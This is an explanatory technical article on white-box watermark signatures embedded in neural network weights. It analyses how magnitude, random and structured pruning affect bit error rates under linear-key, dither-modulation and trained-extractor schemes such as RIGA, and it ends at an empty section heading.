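# Pruning as an attack on signatures embedded in neural network weights

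## Signatures in network weights, and what pruning removes

A neural network contains many numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training so that the network can perform a task such as labelling images or continuing a text. The owner of a trained network may want to prove that someone else's copy came from it. One way is to write a secret string of bits, the signature, into the weights and read it back later with a secret key. Pruning deletes weights, or whole blocks of weights, to make a network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Engineers do this routinely, usually without ownership in mind. But deleting a weight also removes any part of the signature it carried, so pruning can act as an attack on the signature, whether or not anyone intends it to.

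Owners mark neural networks to protect what they invested in making them. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, note that a high-performing network takes large and often proprietary datasets, heavy computation and specialists' time, and conclude that it is its owner's intellectual property. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made the first attempt to mark a network in this way in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They had in mind the websites where researchers share trained models and the shops that might one day sell them. They also pointed out that an owner can put a different signature into each recipient's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. A model's origin is still hard to establish from a product's labelling. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reported research in which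 country-of-origin labels could obscure the upstream models a product depends on.

Reading a signature of this kind requires access to the inside of the network, so the literature calls it a white-box watermark. A black-box watermark needs no such access. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs, then sends those inputs to a suspect service to see whether it gives the same answers. This works against a model hidden behind a web interface, but Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) note in *RIGA* that black-box marks alter the training data and hence the function that the network learns, which is hard to justify in applications such as cancer diagnosis. A white-box signature does not change the network's answers. It therefore offers no protection against someone who queries the model and trains a new network on its answers, because the new network has its own weights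 and the answers do not carry the signature into them.

Some signatures are embedded in the activations, the intermediate values that a layer computes for a particular input. Reading them still requires white-box access. Li and colleagues class these signatures as dynamic because they appear only when the owner feeds in the right inputs, whereas *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) classes methods that change the distribution of activations as static, along with methods that change the weights.

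### How an owner writes and reads a signature

A network usually has far more weights than its task requires, and many different settings of those weights perform the task about equally well. The owner can therefore embed a signature by steering training towards one of these settings that also encodes the signature's bits.

Wang and Kerschbaum put the procedure into a general form that covers most later schemes. Let w stand for the network's weights, m for the signature and k for the key, which has two parts, k_FE and k_ME. Reading takes two steps:

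q = g_wm(w, k_FE)

m = e(q, k_ME)

The first step is feature extraction, in which the function g_wm selects the part of the network that carries the signature. In the simplest case, k_FE is the number of a layer, called the marked layer, and q is the list of that layer's weights. In the second step, the extractor e uses k_ME to turn the features q into bits. In the oldest schemes, k_ME is a matrix of random numbers.

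To write the signature, the owner runs the same two steps during training and penalises the network for every discrepancy between what comes out and what should come out. If d measures the distance between two strings, the signature loss is

E_wm = d(e(g_wm(w, k_FE), k_ME), m)

and the owner trains the network on E_o + λE_wm, where E_o is the ordinary loss on the task and λ sets how much weight the signature gets. In principle d can be the share of wrong bits. In practice that share changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so for strings of bits both Uchida and colleagues and Wang and Kerschbaum use cross-entropy, a smooth quantity that keeps falling as the extractor's output moves closer to the right bit.

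Editing a finished network's weights to embed a signature would be simpler than training the network to carry one, but it reduced accuracy more when Uchida and colleagues tried both on an image classifier. The unmarked network had a test error of 8.04%. A network trained from the start to both classify images and carry the signature held all 256 bits at an error of 7.97%. A gentle edit to the finished network raised the error to 8.52% and left 32% of the bits wrong. A stronger edit got every bit right but raised the error to 10.57%.

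Schemes differ mainly in their choice of g_wm and e, and three families matter for pruning. In the first, founded by Uchida and colleagues, the key is a fixed random matrix. The extractor multiplies the marked layer's weights by this matrix and takes the sign of each result as a bit. In the second, the owner either trains the extractor together with the network, as in RIGA, where e is itself a small neural network, or restricts it to chosen weights. The third applies a random matrix to average activations instead of weights, and its best-known member is *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018). A more recent overview in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds passport-based methods, which tie verification to secret keys inside special modules of the network.

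### The weights of a convolutional layer

Much of the evidence on pruning comes from image classifiers, where the marked layer is often convolutional. A convolutional layer takes a stack of channels as input. In the network's first layer, these may be the red, green and blue parts of a picture. In deeper layers, each channel is the output of one filter in the previous layer. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the input and produces one output channel. It has one square grid of weights for each input channel. If each grid measures S by S, the input has D channels and the layer has L filters, the layer's weights form an S × S × D × L tensor (a table with more than two dimensions).

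One of the layers that Uchida and colleagues marked had 64 filters, each with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of 64 input channels. Each filter held 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, for a total of 64 × 576 = 36,864 in the layer. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing what the network computes. To keep shuffling from affecting the signature, Uchida and colleagues averaged the weights over the 64 filters and wrote the signature into the 576 averages. A key for 256 bits was a matrix with 256 rows and 576 columns, one column for each average.

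The effect of pruning in this example also depends on what the attacker deletes. Setting a single weight to zero leaves the tensor the same size. Removing a whole filter deletes 576 weights and an output channel, so every filter in the following layer loses the 3 × 3 grid of weights applied to that channel. If the following layer is a marked layer of the same size, its list of averages shrinks from 576 to 567, and a key with 576 columns no longer fits. Index alignment here means the match between the key's columns and the weights they were made for.

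### Kinds of pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, write it as a mask. Weight w_i gets a mask value of 1 if |w_i| is at least a threshold a, and 0 otherwise, and the pruned network uses each weight multiplied by its mask value. The method assumes that small weights have the least influence on the output. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, and magnitude pruning remains the usual pruning test for signatures.

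Random pruning sets randomly chosen weights to zero and is mostly used for comparison. It does not always harm the network more than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Cheng and colleagues compared ways of pruning LLaMA-7B, a language model, with tuning afterwards. With 20% of the parameters removed, selection by summed absolute weight gave an average accuracy of 65.0%, against 63.5% for random selection. With 50% removed, random selection did better, at 54.3% against 50.4%.

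Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels, attention heads (the units a language model uses to relate words to one another) or layers. *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical way to prune channels by scoring each one, removing the lowest-scoring share and then training the remainder a little more. The score may be the sum of the absolute weights in the corresponding filter, so structured pruning can also be based on magnitude. It is attractive because a smaller dense tensor runs faster on any machine, while zeros scattered through a large one save time only with special hardware or software.

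*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference in shape. It cut a language model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.0 to about 4.5 billion parameters in several ways. Wanda, which scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of the input it receives, zeroed half the weights and left the model's internal width at 4,096. The structured method Minitron-width reached the same parameter count by narrowing that width to 3,072. A linear key made for the original matrices would still fit the Wanda-pruned model but not the narrower one.

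The attacker must also choose whether to rank weights within each layer or across the whole network. Local pruning, in the terms of *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020), compares weights only with others in the same layer and removes a fixed percentage from each layer. Global pruning ranks the weights of all layers together and removes the smallest. It can leave layers with very different shares of their weights, as Cheng and colleagues report, so a network that has lost 80% of its weights overall may have lost far more or far less in the layer that holds the signature.

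After pruning, most engineers retrain the network to recover accuracy, usually keeping the pruned weights at zero and updating only the rest. How much retraining helps depends on the pruning method. In experiments on fully connected layers, *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) measured the highest sparsity at which a network still met an accuracy criterion. Without retraining, that limit fell by at least 22 percentage points for methods that removed neurons in a single step, but by 1.0 to 3.3 points for most methods that pruned the network gradually during training. Accuracy measured immediately after one-step pruning can therefore overstate the accuracy loss for an attacker who has the data and computing power to retrain.

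Retraining has limits as well. Xu and colleagues pruned half of a language model's parameters and retrained the rest on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The resulting models averaged between 64.4% and 68.1% accuracy across eight benchmarks, depending on the method, while models of the same sizes trained from scratch on the same text averaged 57.7% to 62.1%. But with structured pruning of about 81%, this advantage disappeared. A thief who prunes that heavily and can retrain on that scale therefore gains almost nothing from stealing the weights.

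### Measuring the attack

Bit error rate (BER) is the share of signature bits that the owner reads wrongly. For a signature of n bits Wang and Kerschbaum define it as

BER = (1/n) Σ I[|m̂_i − m_i| > 0.5]

where m_i is the true bit, m̂_i is the extractor's output for it on a scale from 0 to 1, and I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A BER of 0 is a perfect reading. An unrelated network gives about 0.5 for a random signature, the rate of a coin toss; Uchida and colleagues got 0.531 from a network before they had written anything into it. How far the rate may rise before the signature stops counting as proof is a statistical question about the decision threshold.

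BER is a coarse measure because it counts wrong bits without measuring how close the correct ones are to flipping. The extractor computes a bit score for each bit and then thresholds it. The distance between the score and the threshold is the bit's safety margin. If the true bit is 1, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as correct, but a small shift could flip the first. Pruning shifts the scores, but the BER changes only when a score crosses the threshold. Two networks can therefore both have a BER of 0 at 60% sparsity and quite different BERs at 70%.

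The choice of signature can also distort the figure. Uchida and colleagues used a string of ones in their experiments, and their rule decodes a score of exactly zero as a one. If every weight in a marked layer were deleted, their signature would therefore still be decoded without error, whereas about half the bits of a random signature would be wrong.

Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were counted. In their pruning tests, Uchida and colleagues removed a percentage of the marked layer, while Wang and Kerschbaum removed a percentage of all the network's parameters, so the same percentage in the two papers does not mean the same damage to the marked layer. Sparsity does not measure structured pruning, which leaves smaller tensors with no imposed zeros. Xu and colleagues therefore list their structurally pruned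 models at 0% sparsity and report the share of parameters removed as a separate pruning ratio.

Utility loss is the drop in the network's accuracy on its own task after the attack. For language models, researchers often also report perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

A pruning attack succeeds only if the owner can no longer read the signature and the same pruned network still performs well enough to be worth using. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since setting every weight to zero wipes out a random signature along with the network, and deleting a few tiny weights leaves both the accuracy and the signature intact. A high BER is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack unless the pruned network's accuracy is also known.

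The first condition concerns reading the signature rather than erasing it. Jiang and colleagues studied an attack that inserts dummy neurons and reorders the real ones, so that the extractor reads the wrong positions while the signature remains in the network. They undid the rearrangement and read the signature again in every case they tested. Pruning can also defeat the extractor by breaking index alignment, but it destroys values too, and nobody can recompute those from the pruned network alone.

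Definitions also differ on how much an attacker may know. Li and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives ordinary handling, such as compression by a user who isn't trying to remove it, and secure if even a deliberate attacker can't remove it without seriously damaging the model. Wang and Kerschbaum's formal definition of robustness covers any change that preserves accuracy and is independent of the key k. Since k includes k_FE, which identifies the marked layer, the definition doesn't cover an attacker who singles out that layer for pruning. However, when Wang and Kerschbaum tested a different attack, in which the thief writes a second signature over the first, they gave the attacker k_FE.

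## Magnitude pruning of signatures read by a fixed linear key

In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, each bit score is a sum of products of network weights and fixed key entries, so deleting a weight removes its product from the sum. The signature's resistance to pruning therefore depends on how large the deleted products are compared with the whole sum, which can be roughly calculated before any experiment.

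### From weights to bits

If W_il is the weight at position i of filter l, and the layer has L filters, the average for each position is

w_i = (1/L) Σ_l W_il

In the layer that Uchida and colleagues pruned, L is 64 and i runs from 1 to 576. If X_ji is the key's entry for bit j and average i, the bit score is

s_j = Σ_i X_ji w_i

and the extractor reads the bit as 1 if s_j is zero or more, and as 0 otherwise. Since the threshold is zero, a bit's safety margin is simply the size of its score.

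To write the signature, the owner passes each score through the sigmoid function, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)), which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The signature loss is the cross-entropy

E = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

where b_j is the bit that the owner wants. Uchida and colleagues gave it a weight λ of 0.01 in the training loss. The key never changes, and training moves the weights until they fit it.

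Two properties of this loss matter for pruning. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing a score away from the threshold after the bit is already correct, which creates the safety margin. The loss also has the same slope for all 64 weights at a given position, because each enters the average in the same way. The signature therefore shifts all 64 weights by the same amount in the same direction, in addition to whatever they do for the network's own task.

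The published losses indicate roughly how large the margin is. Uchida and colleagues report a final loss of 0.000476 for a 256-bit signature. This must be an average per bit, although their formula is a sum. Their unmarked network had a loss of 1.066 with 53.1% of the bits wrong, and each wrong bit adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a sum would have exceeded 90. An average loss of 0.000476 corresponds to a score of about 7.6.

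Longer signatures have smaller margins. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, the journal version of the same work, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) wrote up to 2,048 bits into the same 576 averages. At 1,024 bits they still read every bit correctly, but the loss rose to 0.0674, which corresponds to a score of only about 2.7. At 2,048 bits, 28% of the bits were wrong before any attack.

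### Three kinds of key

The key can be any matrix of the right shape, and Uchida and colleagues compared three designs. In the direct key, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each bit depends on the sign of one average. In the difference key, each row has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, so each bit depends on which of two averages is larger. In the random key, every entry is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, so each bit depends on all 576 averages. The scores in the last column below follow from the reported losses.

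| Key | Test error | Signature loss per bit | Corresponding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked network) | 8.04% | – | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 | 2.7 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | 7.6 |

With the direct key, the score is the average itself, so a score of 2 requires 64 weights with a mean of 2. That is very large for such a layer, and a histogram of the layer's weights showed a new peak near 2. The difference key also visibly distorted the histogram. The random key did not, because it spreads the change across all 576 averages. Training can raise one bit's score by 7.6 by moving each average by about 0.013 times its key entry. The shifts for 256 bits overlap and add up, but they remain small compared with the values near 2 that the direct key produces.

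The designs would also behave differently under pruning. Under the direct key, each bit depends on a single average and would be lost with it. Magnitude pruning would reach the weights in that average late, since they are among the largest in the layer, but an attacker could also use the peak in the histogram to find them. These points about the direct key are inferred from its design, because Uchida and colleagues chose the random key for the rest of their experiments, including the pruning test.

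### What pruning takes from a score

Let r_i be the part of the average w_i that came from deleted weights. The score after pruning is then

s'_j = s_j − R_j, where R_j = Σ_i X_ji r_i

After pruning, a bit's score is its old score minus the deleted weights' contribution. The bit flips only if that contribution has the same sign as the old score and is at least as large in magnitude.

The order in which an attacker deletes weights can determine whether a signature bit survives. Suppose a layer has one filter with four weights, 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.8, and the key's row for some bit is 1.2, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.7. The four products are 1.08, −0.05, −0.08 and 0.56, and the score is their sum, 1.51. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity deletes the two middle weights, whose products add up to −0.13, so the score rises slightly to 1.64. If the attacker deletes the two largest weights instead, the sparsity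 is the same, but the score drops to −0.13 and the bit flips.

Uchida and colleagues give a similar explanation, that small weights have little influence on the score because it is a product of the weights with constants. Their argument can be extended, because training has pulled the weights towards the key. For a bit that should be 1, a positive weight therefore tends to be multiplied by a positive key entry. If weights and key entries together follow a normal distribution, the expected key entry for a weight of size W is proportional to W. The weight's expected contribution to the score, key entry times weight, is then proportional to W², so a weight twice as large contributes four times as much on average.

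This makes the squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights, a suitable measure of the damage. If pruning removes a share f of the layer's squared norm, it removes on average the same share f of each bit's score. Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, give the expected squared weight that magnitude pruning deletes as

∫ w² p(w) dw, taken from −t to t

where p is the distribution of the weights and t is the pruning threshold. They also note that many weights in neural networks are roughly normally distributed. For a standard normal distribution, deleting a share c of the weights removes

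f = c − 2tφ(t)

of the squared norm, where φ is the normal density. At 65% sparsity the threshold is 0.93 standard deviations, the density there is 0.258, and f comes to 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17.

| Weights deleted | Squared norm removed, smallest first | At random | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17% | 65% | 98% |
| 80% | 35% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 72% | 95% | almost 100% |

Kuzmin and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.6 decibels for a normal distribution pruned at 75%, which means the deleted weights held about 28% of the squared norm. The formula gives the same figure.

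A score of 7.6 would on average fall to about 6.3, 4.9 and 2.1 under magnitude pruning at the three sparsities, and to 2.7, 1.5 and 0.4 under random pruning. Shrinking alone never changes a score's sign, so the errors come from the variation in R_j between bits. If a row of the random key had no relation to the deleted weights, R_j would have a standard deviation equal to the length of the list r. In the worst case, R_j would be about 24 times that length, because a row of 576 standard normal entries has a length of about 24. A guarantee that covered every possible deletion would therefore have to allow for much more damage than magnitude pruning typically causes.

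The percentages in the table depend on the assumption that the weights are normally distributed. If the weights were spread evenly between two limits, deleting the smallest 65% and 80% would remove 27% and 51% of the squared norm. In a layer with a few very large weights, the shares would be smaller than in the table, because those weights hold much of the norm and magnitude pruning does not delete them. The scale of the weights makes no difference, since multiplying the whole layer by ten multiplies both the scores and the deleted contributions by ten. A large score is therefore reassuring only if it is large relative to the weights that produce it.

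### Pruning comes before averaging

The attacker deletes individual weights from the 36,864 in the layer, while the key multiplies the 576 averages, each taken over 64 weights. An average becomes exactly zero only when all 64 of its weights are deleted, so pruning the layer to 80% sparsity does not set 80% of the averages to zero. If the deletions fall evenly, each average keeps about 22 of its weights at 65% sparsity, 13 at 80% and 3 at 95%. With independent deletions at 95% sparsity, fewer than 4% of the averages, or about 22 of the 576, would be zero.

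The averaging, which Uchida and colleagues introduced to guard against reordered filters, thus also helps against pruning. Training adds the same shift to all 64 weights at a position, so they act as 64 noisy copies of one value, and the weights left after most are pruned still contain some of that value. Plain magnitude pruning does not exploit this structure, but an attacker who knows of it could shift the weights, and hence the averages, instead of deleting them.

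### The original pruning experiment

Uchida and colleagues ran the test on a wide residual network, an image classifier with relatively few layers and many filters in each. While training it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, they wrote 256 bits into a 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 layer near the input. They then zeroed a growing share of that layer's weights, either smallest first, largest first, or at random, and read the signature again.

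When the smallest weights were deleted first, the BER was still zero at 65% sparsity. At 80%, 2 of the 256 bits were wrong, a BER of 0.8%. The signature loss rose more slowly than with the other two deletion orders, as expected from the squared-norm argument. At 95% sparsity, many of the sigmoid outputs were still close to one, which is consistent with the estimate above, where a score of 2.1 gives an output of 0.89. Uchida and colleagues suggest that an owner could use these high outputs as evidence that a signature is present even when some bits are wrong.

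They called the absence of errors at 65% surprising and judged the signature sufficiently robust by comparison with earlier compression work. That work had pruned between 16% and 65% of the weights in the convolutional layers of AlexNet, and between 42% and 78% in those of VGGNet, two well-known image classifiers. They added that an error-correcting code could easily repair two wrong bits. Such a code uses some of the signature's capacity for check bits.

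The marked layer, to which these sparsity figures refer, holds roughly 3% of the network's convolutional weights, so 80% sparsity in the layer removes only about 2.5% of them. Nobody would prune only this layer to compress a model, but as an attack it is better targeted than ordinary compression because every deletion falls on the marked layer. The attacker doesn't use the key, so they can't choose the weights that matter most to a particular bit. Nagai and colleagues write that the owner should keep the signature's location secret as well as the key, which would prevent the attacker from targeting the marked layer.

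The 2017 paper and the journal version both give the signature loss and the BER at each sparsity, but neither reports how accurately the pruned network classified images. This omission matters little at 65% sparsity, where the signature survived intact and the attack therefore failed regardless of accuracy. It matters more at higher sparsities. If the network were still useful at 90% or 95%, perhaps after retraining, a thief could keep pruning until many bits failed. The two wrong bits would have no practical importance if the network were already useless by 80%.

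Uchida and colleagues also tested retraining, but separately from pruning. They trained an unpruned marked network further on the same pictures, without the signature loss. The loss per bit rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866, equivalent to a fall in the score from about 7.6 to 7.1, and no bit flipped. Ordinary training evidently has little effect on the signature, but they did not test whether this still holds once pruning has used up part of the margin. They proposed that an owner could compress a network first and write the signature during the retraining that follows. The signature would then lie entirely in weights that had already survived one round of pruning.

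### The signature of ones

The test signature was all ones and a score of zero is decoded as a one, so the BER curve must return to zero at 100% sparsity.

The artefact affects only the far end of the curve, where the layer is nearly or completely empty. The standard normal distribution is symmetric, so a row of the random key is exactly as likely as the same row with all its signs reversed. Reading a 0 with one row is the same task as reading a 1 with the reversed row. A string of ones is therefore as hard to write and as easy to damage as any other string, except where a score is exactly zero. This practically never happens at 65% or 80% sparsity, because each score is still a sum over hundreds of nonzero averages, so the figures at those sparsities stand. A random signature would have removed the artefact without any drawback.

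### Dither modulation, and tests that report accuracy

The missing accuracy figures came three years later, in a comparison with a different way of reading the scores. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, kept the averaging and the random key but replaced the single threshold with a series of alternating bands. Their extractor computes

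θ(s) = e^(α sin βs) / (1 + e^(α sin βs))

with α and β both set to 10, and reads a 1 if the result is at least 0.5. This amounts to checking the sign of sin(10s). Scores from 0 to about 0.31 count as 1, scores from there to about 0.63 count as 0, and so on in both directions.

Using bands increases capacity because training only has to move a score into the nearest band of the right kind, rather than across zero. Li and colleagues used this method to write 1,200 bits into 576 averages without errors, while the single threshold left 15.67% of the bits wrong. But the bands also limit the safety margin, because even a score in the middle of a band is only 0.16 from the nearest edge, however long training continues.

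Pruning can also flip a bit read from the bands by shrinking its score, which doesn't happen with a single threshold. A score of 0.79, in the middle of the second band for 1, drops into a band for 0 once it loses a fifth of its value. Only scores in the two bands next to zero can shrink indefinitely without crossing an edge, and those are read by the same rule as in the original scheme.

Li and colleagues tested both readings on the same kind of wide residual network, again on CIFAR-10. They define pruning as removing the weights with the smallest absolute values, but in the experiment they zeroed weights of the marked layer at random. At equal sparsity, random zeroing damages the signature more than magnitude pruning does. The next table shows results for a 256-bit signature in the last and largest group of layers, where averaging the marked layer's weights over its 256 filters gives 2,304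 values. An unmarked network had a test error of 8.73%.

| Weights zeroed at random | Test error, single threshold | Test error, dither modulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.45% | 8.20% |
| 10% | 8.52% | 8.31% |
| 20% | 8.73% | 8.65% |
| 30% | 8.99% | 8.87% |
| 40% | 9.56% | 10.06% |
| 50% | 10.86% | 12.37% |
| 60% | 15.35% | 19.23% |
| 70% | 21.15% | 25.95% |

The single-threshold signature had a BER of zero at every pruning level tested. The dither-modulation signature had no wrong bits up to 60% pruning, but at 70% it had 17 wrong bits out of 256, a BER of 6.64%. At that level the network misclassified a quarter of the pictures. The lack of errors up to 60% suggests that most of the dither-modulation scores lay in the two bands next to zero, since scores further out would have crossed a band edge well before then. Li and colleagues conclude that the two schemes are equally robust for any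 practical purpose, and the figures support this conclusion for this layer and signature length.

Their reading of the accuracy is less convincing. They describe the error at 30% pruning as much higher than that of the unmarked network, but the differences are 0.14 and 0.26 percentage points, which many thieves would accept. Accuracy doesn't fall substantially until 40% or 50%. They also measured the error without retraining the pruned network, so the later rows probably overstate how much accuracy a thief with access to training data would lose. Even so, a thief who stopped at 30% would have a good network with the whole signature intact.

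If the weights are normally distributed, randomly pruning 70% of them removes about as much of the squared norm as magnitude pruning 94% or 95%. The survival of all 256 bits at that point is not directly comparable with Uchida and colleagues' two errors at 80% sparsity, because this layer has nine averages for every bit of the signature and theirs had just over two. Li and colleagues had also tuned the older scheme before comparing it with their own. With the original sigmoid and 1,024 bits, their network had an error of 12.11% and 7.32% of the bits were wrong. A steeper sigmoid reduced the error to 8.90% and left no bits wrong, and they used it from then on.

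Other layers tolerated much less pruning. For each case, Li and colleagues looked for the highest pruning level that didn't raise the test error too far, and settled on 10% in nearly every case. The figures below are for the single threshold, and the BER was zero in every row.

| Marked layer | Signature | Zeroed at random | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 averages | 256 bits | 10% | 8.15% | 10.23% |
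| 1,152 averages | 256 bits | 10% | 8.02% | 8.49% |
| 1,152 averages | 512 bits | 10% | 8.30% | 8.80% |
| 2,304 averages | 256 bits | 20% | 8.45% | 8.73% |
| 2,304 averages | 4,096 bits | 10% | 8.60% | 9.69% |
| All three layers | 768 bits | 10% | 8.24% | 11.62% |

The layer in the first row has the same size and position as the one in the original experiment. Zeroing a random tenth of its weights lowered accuracy by two percentage points. That removes about 10% of the squared norm, whereas magnitude pruning at 65% removes about 17%. Squared norm is only a rough guide to accuracy, although Kuzmin and colleagues note that error measures of this kind correlate with a network's performance. The 2017 network had therefore probably lost some accuracy at 65% sparsity, at least before retraining. If so, the signature was safer than the BER alone indicates, because pruning would have made the stolen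 network less accurate while every bit was still readable.

The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with the dither-modulation paper, includes a table of test errors for the original scheme under random pruning, but it adds no independent evidence. Its errors after pruning are identical to those in the first five rows above, while some of its errors before pruning are the ones Uchida and colleagues published for their own networks. In the first row, for instance, the survey lists 10.23% beside 7.97%, and part of that difference comes from comparing two different networks. The dither-modulation paper has both figures from the same network, so it is the better source for how pruning affects test error.

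In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) retested a plain linear key by randomly pruning the marked layer and also found it strongly resistant.

### When the threshold is not zero

The resistance of a linear key depends heavily on where its threshold is set. Shrinking a score towards zero does not change its sign, but it can move the score past a threshold that is not at zero. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) gives each of 31 users a different 31-bit code. Much as in the original scheme, it averages the weights over the filters and multiplies them by a fixed random matrix. Training pulls the final scores towards 1 or −1, and the extractor reads a 1 only if the score is above 0.85, so a score of 1 has a margin of just 0.15. By the squared-norm estimate, magnitude pruning would on average reduce the score by this much when it had deleted about 63% of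 the marked layer.

The reported results look far better than that. On a network for handwritten digits, the codes remained readable at every pruning rate tested, while accuracy fell at rates above 95%. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell above 90%, and Chen and colleagues could still read the codes at 99.99%. But the codes were in the network's first convolutional layer, which has only 432 weights in the standard design for CIFAR-10. Deleting 99.99% of those would leave none, so every score would be zero and every bit would read as 0, which matches no user's code. The percentages therefore probably count weights across the whole network, and the marked layer must have kept well over 0.01% of its weights. Rouhani and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in DeepSigns by pruning the smallest weights of each layer separately, although their random matrix multiplies activations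 rather than weights.

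## Magnitude pruning of signatures read by trained or selective extractors

A random matrix extractor stays fixed during training and computes every bit from all the averaged weights of the marked layer. Among later schemes, RIGA replaces the matrix with a small neural network that the owner trains, while Greedy Residuals and NeuralMark read only some of the layer's weights. RIGA and NeuralMark were designed mainly to stop a thief from writing a new signature over the old one, but both also change how pruning affects the bit scores.

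### RIGA's trained extractor

In RIGA, Wang and Kerschbaum use a fully connected network with three layers as the extractor. It takes in the marked layer's weights, averaged over the filters if the layer is convolutional, and puts out one number per bit. Its own parameters, θ, serve as the secret key. The owner trains the extractor and the host network in turns. The host minimises the usual sum of task loss and signature loss, while the extractor minimises

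d(m, F(w; θ)) + d(m_r, F(w_non; θ))

Here F is the extractor, w_non denotes the same layer's weights in an unmarked network, and m_r is a random message. Without the term containing m_r, the extractor could ignore its input and return m for every network. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked networks for each task to supply the w_non examples. The full scheme has another network that makes the marked weights look ordinary, but it is not used to read the signature.

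Training the extractor makes the safety margin harder to interpret. With a fixed key, a bit score can grow only if the weights change, but a trained extractor can also raise the score by enlarging its own parameters. RIGA's signature losses for 256 bits are between 0.000001 and 0.000004, more than a hundred times lower than the 0.000476 that Uchida and colleagues reached, but this doesn't show that the signature is embedded more robustly in the weights.

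The extractor also stores part of the signature. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded a 128 × 128 pixel colour logo, which takes 49,152 numbers to describe, and attribute this capacity to the extractor's adjustable parameters. One of the layers they marked, the third convolutional layer of the image classifier Inception-V3, has only 288 averages in its standard design. Most of the logo must therefore be in the extractor, and the weights mainly let the extractor distinguish the marked network from unmarked ones.

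A small deletion affects such an extractor much as it affects a linear key, because a neural network is close to linear over short distances. Heavy pruning affects the two differently. If every weight in the marked layer is zero, a linear key gives a score of zero for every bit, but a neural network normally has bias terms, constants added at each of its layers, so it still returns a definite string. The training rule suggests that this string could resemble m. For any given bit, the training target for the marked network is always the value in m, while the random targets for the unmarked networks are 0 and 1 about equally often. An extractor that got no information from its input would therefore minimise its expected training error by returning m.

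### RIGA under pruning

Wang and Kerschbaum tested three networks, each with a random signature of 256 bits.

| Task | Marked layer | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Second-to-last fully connected layer of LeNet | 97.92% | 97.80% |
| Classifying faces by gender | Third convolutional layer of Inception-V3 | 95.05% | 96.15% |
| Judging the sentiment of food reviews | Input gate of an LSTM, a layer for processing text | 83.89% | 83.33% |

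They zeroed the smallest weights first, measuring sparsity over the whole network. The signatures in the digit and face classifiers tolerated up to 99% sparsity. In the review classifier, the BER was about 20% (some 51 wrong bits) at 95% sparsity, but the network's accuracy had fallen to around 40%. In a digit classifier that carried the logo, the logo was still easy to recognise at 95% sparsity, but the network had lost a great deal of accuracy.

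Plain magnitude pruning therefore failed as an attack on all three networks. The results at extreme sparsities add little, since a network pruned that heavily would not be worth stealing. The results also do not show that a trained extractor resists pruning better than a linear key. Wang and Kerschbaum note that pruning had already failed against the older schemes, and they included the test for completeness.

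They then deleted the largest weights first. Accuracy fell faster, as expected, but the BER stayed negligible for the digit and face classifiers even beyond 95% sparsity. They called this surprising and inferred that no particular subset of the weights holds much of the signature.

An even spread would explain why the order of deletion matters so little, but not how the signature survives when only the smallest weights remain. By the squared-norm estimate, a linear key would on average keep less than 0.01% of each score if only the smallest 5% of the layer's weights remained. The signature may have survived because the marked layer lost a smaller share of its weights than the network as a whole. If Wang and Kerschbaum ranked all the weights together, a layer of unusually small weights would have lost relatively few in this test, but it would have been among the layers that lost the most when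 they deleted the smallest weights first.

Another possible explanation is that the extractor tends to guess m. If an almost empty layer decodes as m whichever network it came from, a correct reading at 99% sparsity is not evidence of ownership. One could test this by pruning unmarked networks just as heavily and reading them with the same extractor, which should get about half the bits wrong if it does not favor m. Wang and Kerschbaum do not report such a control. They applied one owner's extractor to another owner's network, trained on the same data and marked with the same logo, and got only an extremely blurred image, but neither network had been pruned.

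The paper is also inconsistent about which graph shows which test. According to the text, the first graph shows smallest-first pruning and the second shows largest-first, but the caption labels the first "descending" and the second "ascending". The text is probably right, because it describes accuracy as falling faster in the second graph, and deleting large weights should do more harm. The inconsistency hardly affects the results for the digit and face classifiers, whose signatures survived at 95% in both tests, but it matters more for the review classifier, whose 20% BER would belong to the largest-first test if the caption is right.

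### Pruning neurons and then retraining

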